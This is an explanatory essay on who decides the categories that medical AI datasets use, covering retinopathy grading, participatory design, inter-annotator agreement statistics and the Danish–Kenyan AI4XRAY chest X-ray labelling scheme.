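# Who Defines the Categories a Medical AI Learns: Stakeholders in Health Dataset Design

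## How a medical dataset gets its categories

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that reads X-rays, warns of infections, estimates a patient's risk or answers questions about health. Most of it learns from data already sorted into categories, such as scans that show fluid around the lung, patients who had sepsis or operations that succeeded. The people who chose these categories were often short of time and money, though the categories look like plain medical facts by the time a hospital buys the product. A model trained to find "pneumonia" finds whatever its makers agreed to call pneumonia. Patients, clinicians, engineers, managers, regulators and the designers who plan how a product will work for its users all have a stake in the choice, but they don't have an equal say. This can affect whether a model tracks the illness that matters in care and whether it works equally well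 for different groups of patients.

Most of these systems use supervised learning. Engineers collect many examples, such as photographs of the eye, and label each one with the category or value that the model should produce for it. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that takes in a photograph and gives a score for each possible label. When the scores don't match the attached label, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across the whole collection. Engineers then run the model on a test set, made up of examples it was not trained on, and count how often its output matches the labels there. Practitioners call the labels used as right answers in training and testing the ground truth. Neither step involves examining the patient again. If the labels are consistently wrong in the same way, the model learns the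 error and the test counts it as correct. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, warns that a test accuracy of 94% therefore does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

### One dataset, six decisions

Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and clinics photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to catch the damage before they lose their sight. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team led from Google Research turned such photographs into a dataset. The work is old by the standards of the field, but the team made every decision that a medical dataset still requires, and the paper reports how several of those decisions affected the results.

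The first step is to choose a problem. Here it was to use photographs from screening clinics to identify eyes that a specialist should examine. The organisation that builds the system usually makes this choice alone. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects, in health and other fields, that reported using participatory methods. Only eight involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool.

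The team next chose a target, the quantity that the model predicts. The target covered the severity of the retinopathy and the presence of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Diagnosing oedema properly generally takes stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. The dataset held only flat photographs, so the team instead used hard exudates, bright fatty deposits that can accompany the swelling. The exudates are a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for what people care about.

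Data scientists tend to choose the target, and they choose it from the data they already have. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, seven of them in healthcare. One wanted to predict the "health complications" of diabetes and switched the target from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. The kidney measurements among the model's inputs came close to defining the new outcome, and the interviewee accepted this only because the project aimed to demonstrate a method. Another gave up on a model to flag coeliac disease in a general clinic because the only patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. Several interviewees held to fixed cut-offs for predictive performance but were more willing to compromise on validity, which is whether the target measures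 the intended concept at all. A team that wants to predict patients' medical needs can end up predicting their medical costs in this way.

A target still needs a label scheme, which is the full set of permitted labels with their definitions and relations. Krause and colleagues used an international clinical scale with five grades: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Graders can still disagree when using this scale. A red dot can be a microaneurysm (a bulge in a tiny vessel) or a small haemorrhage, and if the eye shows nothing else, that distinction determines whether the grade is mild or moderate. Some of the specialists also treated exudates within two disc diameters as grounds for referral, although the protocol set the limit at one.

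Teams that cannot adopt an existing scale as it is have to write their own. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed twelve members of Google Health teams in ophthalmology, radiology, pathology and dermatology. Typically, an engineer who knew what the model required and a clinical specialist who knew the medicine drafted the labelling task together. Much of the work went into reconciling the two. A doctor assessing glaucoma has the patient's age, family history, eye pressure and earlier visits, while the person labelling has a single photograph. One team first asked doctors to choose between "present" and "absent", found that this made them very uncomfortable, and moved to graded options such as "low" and "likely". Wording also mattered. If the aim is to miss few cases, a clinical specialist in radiology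 preferred to ask whether a condition can be ruled out rather than how confident the reader is that it may be present. The instruction documents ranged from two to 87 pages.

Some researchers think designers should have more say in a dataset's categories than they do. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations for *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*. They argue that human needs must shape the training data as well as the interface, so designers should help create the ground truth. The workflows they found rarely began with users' needs. In a chest X-ray project in Denmark and Kenya, radiologists and engineers negotiated the categories.

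Annotators then assign the labels. Three groups labeled the retinopathy photographs: graders at EyePACS, a screening network; ophthalmologists and final-year trainees; and, for a small portion, retina specialists. The work was split because the training set held more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people, and paying US-licensed ophthalmologists to relabel them all would have cost too much. The team kept both the network's grades and the ophthalmologists' grades, and trained the model to predict each separately.

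Annotators seldom choose the definitions they apply. *Discipline and Label* (2024), a critical study of data annotation, describes a common arrangement in which domain experts and developers set the definitions and pass them to a separate group of annotation workers. Senior doctors do not always follow the definitions they are given. One clinical specialist told Freeman and colleagues that the best annotator on a glaucoma project was an optometrist, because the glaucoma experts tended to trust their gut and ignore the guidelines.

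When annotators disagree, a project needs adjudication, a procedure for turning their conflicting labels into one. Krause and colleagues list three common forms: the majority wins, a more senior colleague decides, or the group talks until everyone agrees. To compare the first and third, they had three retina specialists grade the test photographs separately and then discuss every one on which they had differed. Measured against the final consensus on moderate or worse disease, each specialist alone correctly cleared 99% of eyes without it (specificity) but caught only 74% to 82% of eyes with it (sensitivity). The majority vote caught 88%, and the remaining 12% were identified only in discussion. The developers had chosen the rule that the clinicians followed in these discussions. Gitau also objects that majority votes erase the fact that a case was borderline.

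The last decision was the test set, which contained 1,958 photographs from 998 people who were not in the training data. Developers usually choose the test set too, so they help decide how their own product is judged. In this project, the adjudication rule affected which improvements the test could detect. When the team gave the model sharper images and scored it on mild or worse disease against the majority grades, the AUC barely changed. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.) Against the consensus grades, the same change raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. A team with only the cheaper majority grades might well have dropped the improvement.

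### Ground truth as a construction

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that people construct every ground truth, so the same photographs can have two sets of right answers. Constructing a ground truth means deciding which sources of knowledge count, how to interpret the observations, what values to record, and who assigns and checks them. A competent team could make any of these decisions differently and end up with a different dataset for the same task. A model's accuracy is therefore measured against one of several possible records of the world, and its reliability is "situated", meaning that it holds in a particular context and may not hold in others.

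The choice of categories also matters when a dataset contains measurements rather than doctors' opinions, though this is less obvious. In the paper's example, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new model, which reached 92%. Part of such a gain comes from the merging itself, because confusing two similar terrains no longer counts as an error once they share a class. Whether the second dataset is better depends on whether mission planners can choose a rover's landing site with five classes or need a distinction that only the 14 preserve. A medical team could raise its model's score in the same way by merging mild and moderate disease, and a doctor could not tell from the score that it had done so.

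Högberg and colleagues reject the view that these datasets are simply the best representations of natural facts. They argue that anyone who retraces the steps will find points where a different choice would have led to a different dataset. This is true, but the retinopathy project shows that the alternatives are not all equally defensible. Krause and colleagues examined 193 photographs on which the majority of a separate panel of ophthalmologists had disagreed with the specialists' consensus. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, and in 20% the disagreement came from image artefacts, which dust on a lens can cause. Dust is not a lesion under any classification scheme. However, the specialists agreed on the line between moderate and severe disease only after they had tightened the definitions. A finished label does not show whether a disagreement was resolved by identifying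 what was in the image or by deciding where to draw a line.

Högberg and colleagues cite the familiar finding that medical experts differ from one another and from their own earlier readings, which counts against treating the expert as an oracle who is always right or as a neutral sensor. They also say that more data, or more kinds of data, may improve performance without removing the contingency. They mostly assert this rather than argue for it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. An OCT scan would show whether the retina is swollen, but somebody would still have to decide how much swelling counts.

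The last objection is that all this is too much work. They reply that the work is necessary, but that is easier to defend for documentation than for their more ambitious proposal to build several ground truths for one problem and compare the results. Krause and colleagues had the resources to fully adjudicate fewer than 6,000 of 1.6 million photographs. With similar resources, building several small test sets seems feasible, but building several training sets does not.

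### Three patterns of label design

Labelling teams differ in how long they leave their categories open to change. Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, studied teams that depend on domain experts and found three patterns, which Guerdan and colleagues summarise. In *principled* design, the team plans from the top down and sets the guidelines before labelling starts. In *iterative* design, it works from the bottom up and leaves room to refine the guidelines during labelling. In *improvisational* design, it treats the labelling as open-ended, and the categories emerge from the work.

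The patterns differ in who has power over the categories. Under a principled design, whoever writes the guidelines sets the categories before annotation begins. An iterative design allows annotators' objections to change them. One of Guerdan's interviewees worked with a vet to define animal diseases, reviewing misclassified cases and adding rules over 20 to 30 rounds, and was satisfied when about 10% of diseases were still mislabelled at the end. Improvisation probably gives annotators the most freedom, but the meaning of a label may change within a few months.

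Real projects mix the three. The Google Health teams piloted their guidelines on a small group, measured how well the annotators agreed, discussed the worst cases and revised the guidelines. They repeated this until agreement reached a threshold, then finalised the guidelines and began large-scale labelling. The retinopathy team started from a fixed clinical scale, but its specialists were still refining the boundaries between grades during adjudication.

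### Degrees of participation

People who take part in these discussions can have very little influence or a great deal. Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions of participatory work, from workplace design to democratic theory, and set out four modes of participation. The right-hand column below shows how each mode applies to a label scheme.

| Mode | What stakeholders do | Applied to a label scheme |
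|---|---|---|
| Consult | Express preferences, for instance by ranking options | Patients answer a survey about which conditions matter |
| Include | Deliberate about options that others have defined | Clinicians discuss two draft schemes |
| Collaborate | Help create the candidate designs | Patients and clinicians draft labels with the engineers |
| Own | Shape the procedure and decide the outcome | A stakeholder body sets the rules and approves the scheme |

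Votes and vetoes do not belong to any single row, because their value depends on how many seats a group holds and what is on the agenda. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), the classic treatment, sorts American urban programmes onto eight rungs, from manipulation up to citizen control. In New Haven, officials who had already written a funding proposal asked a hostile public meeting for a show of hands on a health clinic. Arnstein classes this vote as misused consultation. A few hand-picked residents on a board count as "placation", since the other members can outvote them. Philadelphia's residents won five of 11 seats on a policy committee and a limited veto, since no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and negotiated away any differences. Arnstein calls this partnership. New Haven's residents later held 11 of 21 seats, a majority, which counts as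 delegated power, although federal law still gave the city council the final say.

Doctors on a labelling panel vote on every image but may have no vote on the categories. Patients usually vote on neither. Freeman and colleagues describe their process as a form of participatory co-design, which seems fair for the clinicians, but they interviewed programme managers, clinical specialists, an engineer and a user-experience researcher, not patients. All of Delgado's 80 projects let stakeholders influence the user interface, but only eight allowed input on the model itself, such as its features, objective or decision thresholds. In 74, project leaders chose most of the participants. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, a paper on patient and public involvement in health research, identifies developing AI jointly with members of the public as perhaps the area with the least work.

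Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should hand ownership to its stakeholders, and one of their interviewees protested that participants have lives to live. Patients cannot tell whether a red dot is a haemorrhage, but some decisions don't require that skill. Krause and colleagues set their model to be highly sensitive, and when it missed the consensus by two grades or more, it graded too high in 53 of 56 cases. The patients who would have to make the trip can help decide how many needless referrals are worth one caught case.

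### Measuring agreement

Annotators will disagree no matter who takes part, and a project has to report by how much. Suppose two readers check the same 100 images for signs of a disease. Each labels ten images as showing it, with four in common.

| | Reader B: ill | Reader B: not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: ill | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Reader A: not ill | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

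*Raw agreement* is the share of images on which they gave the same answer: 4 + 84, or 88%.

*Cohen's kappa* takes off the agreement that chance alone would produce. If each reader scattered ten labels at random, both would call the same image ill 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would call it healthy 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% without looking. The readers beat that by 6 points out of a possible 18:

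κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

*Prevalence-adjusted kappa* replaces the 82% agreement expected by chance with 50%, as though ill and healthy were equally common. That gives (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76. The argument for this is that ordinary kappa drops as a condition gets rarer, even if the readers disagree on the same number of images. If each reader had labelled 50 images as ill, with the same twelve disagreements, ordinary kappa would also have been 0.76. But the adjusted figure is always twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 88%.

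*Positive agreement* leaves out the images that both readers marked as healthy. It is twice the number of images that both readers gave the label, divided by the total number of times they used it: (2 × 4) / (10 + 10) = 0.40. The same calculation for the healthy images gives 0.93.

The same table gives raw agreement of 0.88, prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.76, positive agreement of 0.40 and ordinary kappa of 0.33. Someone who saw only the first two figures would think the readers agreed on almost everything. Those figures are high because neither reader saw disease in 84 of the images. At least one reader saw disease in the other 16, and they disagreed on 12 of those. If each reader had marked ten images as diseased, with no overlap, raw agreement would still be 0.80 and prevalence-adjusted kappa 0.60, but positive agreement would be zero and ordinary kappa slightly negative. Positive agreement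 doesn't correct for chance, however, and it rests on few cases when a label is rare, so it is safest to publish the table itself. Gitau would require agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa before interpreting any claim about a model's performance.

Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Gitau works on bone marrow smears, where the plasma cells used to diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells, so a model can score well overall while doing poorly on plasma cells. Accuracy can also hide an annotator's poor work. One of the Google Health teams mixed images with known answers into the annotators' normal work and noticed that one annotator was unusually fast. This annotator's accuracy was not dramatically lower than anyone else's, but their sensitivity was close to zero because they were calling almost every image healthy, and most of the images were.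 The team removed the annotator and their labels. The other three teams relied on spot checks.

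## Chest X-ray labels negotiated by radiologists and engineers in Denmark and Kenya

Danish hospitals take up to 650,000 chest X-rays a year, and a patient with a critical illness may wait days before a radiologist reads theirs. The images are hard to read because organs and bones cast shadows on one another, and doctors overlook up to 3% of critical cases. The University of Copenhagen's *New AI system will detect critical heart and lung diseases faster* gives these figures and announces AI4XRAY, a project to build software that moves urgent X-rays to the front of the queue and gives the radiologist a second opinion. Someone had to decide which findings to include, because such software can only flag findings on a predefined list.

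*Ground Truth Or Dare* (Zając, Avlona and colleagues, 2023) is probably the fullest account of how a medical label scheme is made. The researchers studied three organisations with 46 participants, and sat in on 15 working-group meetings at the first between May 2021 and February 2023. The paper anonymises the organisations, but Zając's doctoral thesis, which includes the paper, places the research in the Danish–Kenyan AI4XRAY project. The other two organisations were a large technology company that makes tools for cancer imaging and a start-up that matches patients with clinical trials.

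The working group was based in Denmark and had nine members: three radiologists, four engineers and computer or data scientists, and two researchers who study how people use technology. Twelve more doctors, five in Denmark and seven in Kenya, gave feedback on the scheme. Neither group included patients. The observers also designed the labelling software, so they saw the work closely but had a stake in it.

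### Five constraints on the scheme

Zając and colleagues group their observations into five factors. Regulation, the context of creation and use, and commercial and operational pressure come from outside the team and limit the data available to it. Epistemic differences (disagreements over what counts as knowledge) and the limits of labelling arise in the work itself.

Regulation limited the team early on to collecting X-rays and their written reports, and privacy concerns left it without the links that put each patient's images in date order. Radiologists normally want to know whether a shadow was already there the year before. Without the links, annotators could not compare images, so labels such as "new" or "worse" would have made no sense. The data scientists had negotiated for the data they believed were necessary and sufficient, and by the time the doctors explained what was missing,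 it was too late. Privacy rules can also hinder checks for unfairness. A data scientist at the technology company said that people wanted to know whether a product was fair to all demographic groups, but the company could not use the data needed to find out.

The context in which a dataset is made affects both its vocabulary and its contents. Danish radiologists use the word "infiltrat" as a synonym for consolidation, which is lung tissue where fluid, pus or cells have replaced the air. A radiologist in the working group knew that this usage wasn't strictly correct and suspected that the Danish word was broader. If the finished system reported an infiltrate, doctors in different countries could therefore interpret it differently. The team checked its labels against English translations, which can catch a wrong word but does not ensure that doctors in two countries use the term for the same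 findings.

The first version of the scheme was also based on Danish data, so it missed conditions that matter in Kenya but almost never appear in Denmark. An engineer remembered the phrase "aortic unfolding due to chronic hypertension" from the Kenyan reports, meaning that the main artery has widened and straightened after years of high blood pressure. The group discussed where it could go in the hierarchy. A Kenyan radiologist, meanwhile, had not seen cystic fibrosis in ten years of practice, although textbooks cover it extensively. Adding labels was easy, but the X-rays still came from one country, and the team struggled to find enough examples of conditions that are common elsewhere. The same radiologist noted that developing countries usually consume technology that others produce: "We may find ourselves hitched to tech that doesn't serve our needs."

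Commercial pressure limited the number of labels. Experienced radiologists are expensive, so the AI4XRAY team capped the number of images they would label, which limited how many categories would have enough examples. The team had access to 2.5 million X-rays and planned to have experts annotate 40,000 of them. A condition found in one X-ray in a thousand would appear about 40 times in that set. Splitting it into two equally common subtypes would leave about 20 examples of each for training and testing combined. One engineer compared this with a competitor that had 127 findings and 800,000 images, each labelled by three radiologists. Pehrson and Schiavone, in *Automatic Annotation of Danish Chest X-ray Reports*, have since tried to avoid the expense by using software to extract labels from written reports.

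Competitors also influenced the categories more directly. After seeing a rival system's output separate consolidation from nodules (small round spots), the group asked why its own scheme didn't. The system's expected use mattered too. One radiologist saw little value in a mass label for helping radiologists with detection, because they can easily see a mass, but thought it could be useful for flagging X-rays that nobody had read yet. A computer scientist pointed out that an American company would want to find everything, to avoid lawsuits and earn money from treatment, whereas a public health service treats only what needs treating.

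The clearest epistemic difference concerned a score for the patient's "general state". To let the system sort cases by urgency, the team asked radiologists to give each patient one of three values from a single chest X-ray. Radiologists don't use such a score in their daily work, so they made up methods. One assumed the worst that the image could mean, and another said "it was mostly a gut feeling". The data scientists got the kind of values they had asked for, and a model can be trained to predict them, but the values depended on how each radiologist guessed. This is a serious weakness in a project whose main purpose was to put urgent patients first.

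The doctors also had misconceptions. One radiologist suggested a single label for nodules and masses, assuming a programmer could separate them by size later. The data did not allow this, and it took a joint discussion to clear up the misunderstanding.

Doctors ran into practical problems when they used the labelling software. Radiologists usually read X-rays on special diagnostic screens, but on ordinary screens they missed small changes and left them unlabelled. Some marked findings with a laptop's touchpad, which was frustrating and imprecise. One senior radiologist opened the program, saw how difficult the task was and closed it again. Another annotator skipped part of the guidelines because the software seemed to work without them. In one trial, the organiser had told the annotators to expect some normal X-rays but could not find any that they had marked as normal. The organiser wondered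 whether they had overlooked the "normal" button. A senior colleague thought that people who are asked to label findings expect findings, and over-report to be safe. A better button would address only the first of these possible causes.

### Who had the first say

According to Zając and colleagues, data scientists largely owned the process in all three organisations because the datasets existed to train models. In the X-ray project, they had settled what data to collect before the doctors could object. The team also chose a type of model that matched the industry standard, which added requirements for the labels. The doctors then debated medical questions within limits that others had set, and they had little room to correct data scientists' mistaken ideas about their work. The main applicant for the project's DKK 13.8 million grant was also a technical group, the University of Copenhagen's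 computer science department. Its partners were Rigshospitalet, Denmark's largest hospital, and an IT company called Unumed.

The radiologists' own publications describe the work differently. Researchers from the same three partners published several studies of a scheme for labelling chest X-rays, almost certainly the one that Zając and colleagues watched being developed. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022) write in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* that the initial labels were created "with the aid of two radiologists", and that a team of doctors, engineers and data scientists then helped to correct them. Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* that the two radiologists "led" the work and the others assisted. These accounts may all be true. Radiologists could have written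 nearly every label while data scientists decided what the labels were for and which data they had to fit, although a reader of the finished scheme would see only the radiologists' part.

The Kenyan doctors had less influence than either group. They gave feedback on a scheme for images that had already been collected in Denmark, and the university's announcement lists only Danish partners. Li and colleagues chose labels partly for their local prevalence and wanted Danish radiologists to recognise them, since the final datasets would be Danish. That makes sense for a Danish product, but it fits poorly with the global ambitions that Zając and colleagues report. For a later field study, *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues visited nine medical sites in Denmark and Kenya and asked radiologists at work what they would want from AI. Five of the seven doctors whom the 2023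 paper thanks by name as participants are co-authors of this study. They had a much larger role in it, but the study was about what AI should do, not the design of the labels.

### Six readers and 100 X-rays

Existing schemes for labelling chest X-rays ranged from 14 labels in CheXpert to more than 180 in PadChest. Li and colleagues wrote their own and arranged the labels as a tree. "Decreased translucency", an area that looks whiter than it should, branched into narrower labels such as "infiltrate", which branched into "infectious infiltrate". A reader who was unsure could stop at the broader label. The team tested the scheme on six radiologists: two novices with one or two years' experience, two with three to ten years and two with more than ten. Each worked alone, without any information about the patients, and labelled the same 100 X-rays from Rigshospitalet twice, at least three weeks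 apart.

The table shows how many of the 100 X-rays each reader gave a particular label in the first round.

| Label | Novices | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious infiltrate | 0, 2 | 3, 6 | 30, 13 |
| Infiltrate | 21, 12 | 24, 33 | 24, 2 |
| Decreased translucency | 51, 31 | 11, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Pleural effusion | 8, 22 | 32, 24 | 38, 27 |
| Blunted costophrenic angle | 31, 21 | 24, 5 | 3, 0 |
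| Atelectasis | 14, 22 | 13, 9 | 50, 25 |
| Normal | 4, 11 | 11, 19 | 11, 23 |

Experienced readers used the label "infectious infiltrate" in 13 to 30 cases, while novices used it in 0 to 2. On one X-ray, a novice labelled a finding as decreased translucency, an intermediate reader called it an infiltrate and an experienced reader called it an infection. The category a model learns for an image therefore depends heavily on who labelled it. Li and colleagues interpret these differences as a sign that training gives radiologists the confidence to be specific.

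The two experienced readers used "infectious infiltrate" 43 times between them, but they agreed on only about three X-rays, a positive agreement of 0.14. The novices had a near-perfect kappa of 0.96 on the same label because they hardly ever used it. Li and colleagues suggest that projects need experienced annotators for complex diagnoses. They may be right, but their results don't establish it. The study had no independent record of which patients had an infection, so it cannot show whether the experienced readers were more accurate or only more willing to commit to a diagnosis.

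Li and colleagues distinguish descriptive labels, which name what is visible, such as fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), from interpretive labels, which name its cause, such as an infection. Across all six readers, positive agreement was 0.61 for pleural effusion, 0.53 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 0.11 for infection. Their main conclusion is that descriptive labels could help radiologists with different levels of experience to agree.

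The figures support a slightly different conclusion, that agreement was highest for familiar findings with one obvious name. The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and fluid collecting there (pleural effusion) blunts it. "Blunted costophrenic angle" describes the image more literally than "pleural effusion", yet its positive agreement was only 0.25. Novices often chose the blunted angle, while experienced readers nearly always chose pleural effusion. When Li and colleagues counted the two labels as one, positive agreement rose to 0.67. Some readers had presumably seen the same thing and described it at different levels, so part of the disagreement came from the scheme offering two names for it.

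Readers also agreed well on broad categories. Positive agreement reached 0.84 when every label under "decreased translucency" counted as the same answer. The Mars investigators got the same gain by merging types of terrain, and the drawback is also the same. Merged labels hide differences that matter, such as the one between an infection and a collection of fluid, which need different treatment. The disagreement over "atelectasis", the collapse of part of a lung, would be easier to fix. One experienced reader used the label on 50 X-rays, and nobody else used it on more than 25. Li and colleagues think this could be because the guidelines had not distinguished between thin, line-like collapse and the collapse of a whole segment.

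Pehrson and colleagues then analysed what the same six clinicians had labelled outside the lungs, such as enlarged hearts, fractures and medical devices. Overall kappa was 0.87 and positive agreement was 0.25. They used a version of kappa that, like the prevalence-adjusted one, gives high scores to labels that readers rarely use. The label for diseased lymph nodes had a kappa of 0.92 and a positive agreement of zero. The published figures imply that the six readers used it twelve times in total and that no two of them applied it to the same X-ray. The label for a wrongly placed device, such as a tube, had a kappa of 0.93 and a positive agreement of 0.18.

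Pehrson and colleagues put too much weight on the findings that everyone agreed were absent when they conclude that the annotations are consistent and reliable across levels of experience, and that less experienced clinicians might be good enough to label large datasets. Even clinicians who relabelled the same X-rays a few weeks later had an average positive agreement of only 0.38 with their own earlier labels. A model has to learn what a fracture looks like from the images labelled as fractures, and the clinicians often chose different images.

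The low figure should also be read with care because it is a plain average over 22 labels, eight of which scored zero. Some of those eight were catch-alls, such as "other", that almost nobody used. The team had also picked the X-rays for their lung findings, so many of the other conditions were rare. The readers agreed well on distinctive findings, with a positive agreement of 0.81 for air trapped under the skin. A hundred X-rays are too few to measure how well doctors can label a misplaced tube.

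### The dispute over patient information

The readers in both Copenhagen studies saw neither referral notes nor medical histories. Zając and colleagues record an argument over this in the working group's project. The data scientists saw labelling as a different task from clinical work, and they regarded background information as a source of bias. For example, if a referral mentions heart failure, a radiologist may look for stasis (fluid backing up into the lungs) and pay less attention to everything else. Another argument for their view is that if a model will receive only the image, a label based on the referral note trains it to find something that may not be in the image.

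A senior radiologist in Denmark replied that this was like showing a surgeon a patient's scars and asking which operation the patient had had. To make up for the missing information, the radiologist imagined a patient and described the X-ray with that patient in mind. If others did the same, context still influenced the labels, but each annotator worked from a different imagined patient instead of the same facts, which is worse for consistency.

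At least part of the disagreement was between people who designed the task and people who had to carry it out. Zając and colleagues mostly present it as one between engineers and doctors, but they illustrate the data scientists' view with a remark about not biasing annotators towards stasis, and the speaker was a senior radiologist in the working group, according to their list of participants.

Both Li and colleagues and Pehrson and colleagues note that earlier studies were inconclusive about whether clinical information helps radiologists read chest X-rays. The Copenhagen researchers also seem undecided. In 2022 they listed the lack of clinical information as a possible source of bias in their study, but in 2025 they presented leaving it out as a way to minimise bias.

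Li and colleagues observe that identifying a pneumothorax or an effusion takes almost no information beyond the image, but they argue that software for detecting infection must learn from several sources. Withholding the patient's history should therefore probably do little harm to labels for pneumothorax and effusion, but much more to "infectious infiltrate" or "general state". A simple test would be to have the same readers label the same X-rays with and without the referral note, then compare the results for each label. The test would also need outside evidence of who was ill, such as laboratory results, because readers given the same misleading note may agree on the wrong label.

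### How the team revised the labels

After the 2022 study, the team made the labels as descriptive as it could. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* (Li, Pehrson and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for written reports, with 63 labels for findings that are present and 62 for findings that are absent. This version keeps the interpretive labels but puts them under a separate heading, "Differential diagnosis", the medical term for the list of conditions that could explain what a doctor sees. The team kept them because a written report contains more detail than an image. The radiologist who writes a report normally has the referral, so labels taken from reports can reflect some of the context that the image annotators lacked.

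Six people with different backgrounds applied the new scheme to 200 reports without seeing the X-rays. The researchers compared their labels with those on which at least two of three senior radiologists had agreed, using a correlation score that runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. For findings that were present, a radiologist with six years' experience scored 0.77. A medical student scored 0.71, the same as a radiologist with two years' experience. A doctor from another specialty scored 0.64, and a radiographer (a technician who takes the images) with 15 years' experience scored 0.57. Li and colleagues suggest that general medical knowledge may prepare people better for this task than specialised experience outside radiology. There was only one person in each role, so the result could also reflect this student's individual ability.

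Annotators still disagreed about "infiltrate". When the senior radiologists chose it, the others matched it with six other labels, four more specific and two more general. According to the University of Copenhagen's announcement, the Danish health service would save an estimated DKK 221 million a year if faster readings shortened pneumonia patients' hospital stays by at least a day. But pneumonia is an infection, and infection was among the labels on which the six image readers agreed least. If the system reports only an infiltrate, its users can rely more on the label, but they still have to work out which flagged patients have pneumonia.

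None of the three Copenhagen studies compares the old and new schemes on the same X-rays or trains a model to see which works better. There is good evidence that the original labels caused disagreement, but no direct evidence yet that the new ones cause less. Meanwhile, Unumed had a prototype to help doctors read X-rays by February 2024, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Unumed lends doctors a helping hand* (2024).

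### How other teams make ground truth

Few projects spend nearly two years on a written labelling scheme with radiologists from two countries. For *Zones of (un)certainty*, Luitse and Blanke (2026) interviewed 12 people who labelled data at two Dutch university medical centres between March and June 2025. All were PhD candidates, five of them doctors in intensive care and seven AI researchers. The AI researchers often labelled the scans themselves because there were too few specialists. Three of these researchers were outlining structures inside the heart's arteries. One said that a single frame had taken an hour at first and still took half an hour, so they had labelled only 2% of their data.

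These researchers had no separate group of doctors to negotiate with, so they looked for medical advice when they noticed they needed it. One was marking knee implants on scans and realised they didn't fully know what an implant looked like in real life. They showed screenshots to clinicians. The clinicians said some of what the researcher had marked was not part of the implant, and the researcher gradually built up a protocol. Asking for advice this way takes fewer resources than a working group, but it only catches the mistakes the researcher thinks to ask about.

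Luitse and Blanke argue that annotators work until a label is "certain enough" and then move on. A doctor who was classifying heart rhythms sometimes consulted colleagues, and if all three disagreed, recorded the case as impossible to judge and left it out. This is reasonable for training data, but doing the same with a test set removes the hardest cases, so the model's score will overstate how well it performs in a hospital. One of the artery researchers took the model's good performance as a sign that the labels were right, but this is weak evidence because a model can also learn a consistent mistake.

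One Dutch project now uses a language model to help match 73,334 variables from hospital records to a standard list of intensive-care concepts. The model proposes a match, one PhD candidate makes the decision and another checks it. If they can't agree, they ask a specialist at the hospital that supplied the data. A team member expected to get through a batch of 60,000 in about three weeks and thought doing it by hand would take a hundred times as long. Because the reviewers start from the model's proposal and work at that speed, they may let through a plausible error that they would not have made themselves.

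Högberg, in *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), interviewed 15 AI researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands about what makes a ground truth good. Their criteria included whether humans had made the labels, how good the medical experts were and how old the data was. Luitse and Blanke summarise the findings: the reliability of labels varies between hospitals and groups of experts, and developers often lack the medical knowledge to compare them. Data scientists can therefore make the first decisions about a dataset without being able to judge the quality of its labels. This may be why the Copenhagen team put so much effort into agreement statistics, which a data scientist can check without being able to read an X-ray.

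Högberg also draws on a study by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) of hospital managers who were assessing five machine-learning tools and wanted to know why the tools performed poorly. The tools' ground truths contained experts' conclusions but not the practical know-how doctors used to reach them. Similarly, the Danish annotators had to deliver conclusions without the earlier images and patient histories they would normally use.

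British researchers had the same problem with health records. For *We'll have to see how it works*, Henkin, Remfry and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 members of three research consortia in early 2023 that were using AI to study people with several long-term conditions. Data scientists did most of the analysis and brought the results to clinicians for "sense checking". A clinician might tell them that a pattern never occurs in practice, or that an apparent exception is very common. This is useful, but the clinicians contributed later than the Danish radiologists did, once the data and often the model already existed.

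The British consortia involved patients because their funder requires it. Henkin and colleagues interviewed two of the coordinators who work with these patients, but no patients themselves, so the patients' views are second-hand. According to one coordinator, patients talked a lot about quality of life, which the records did not directly measure, and a researcher then looked for a proxy. The Danish doctors who wanted the dates of earlier X-rays had also said so after the data was collected. Both groups could have changed what the model learned if someone had asked them before choosing the data.

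## Public chest X-ray datasets labelled by software

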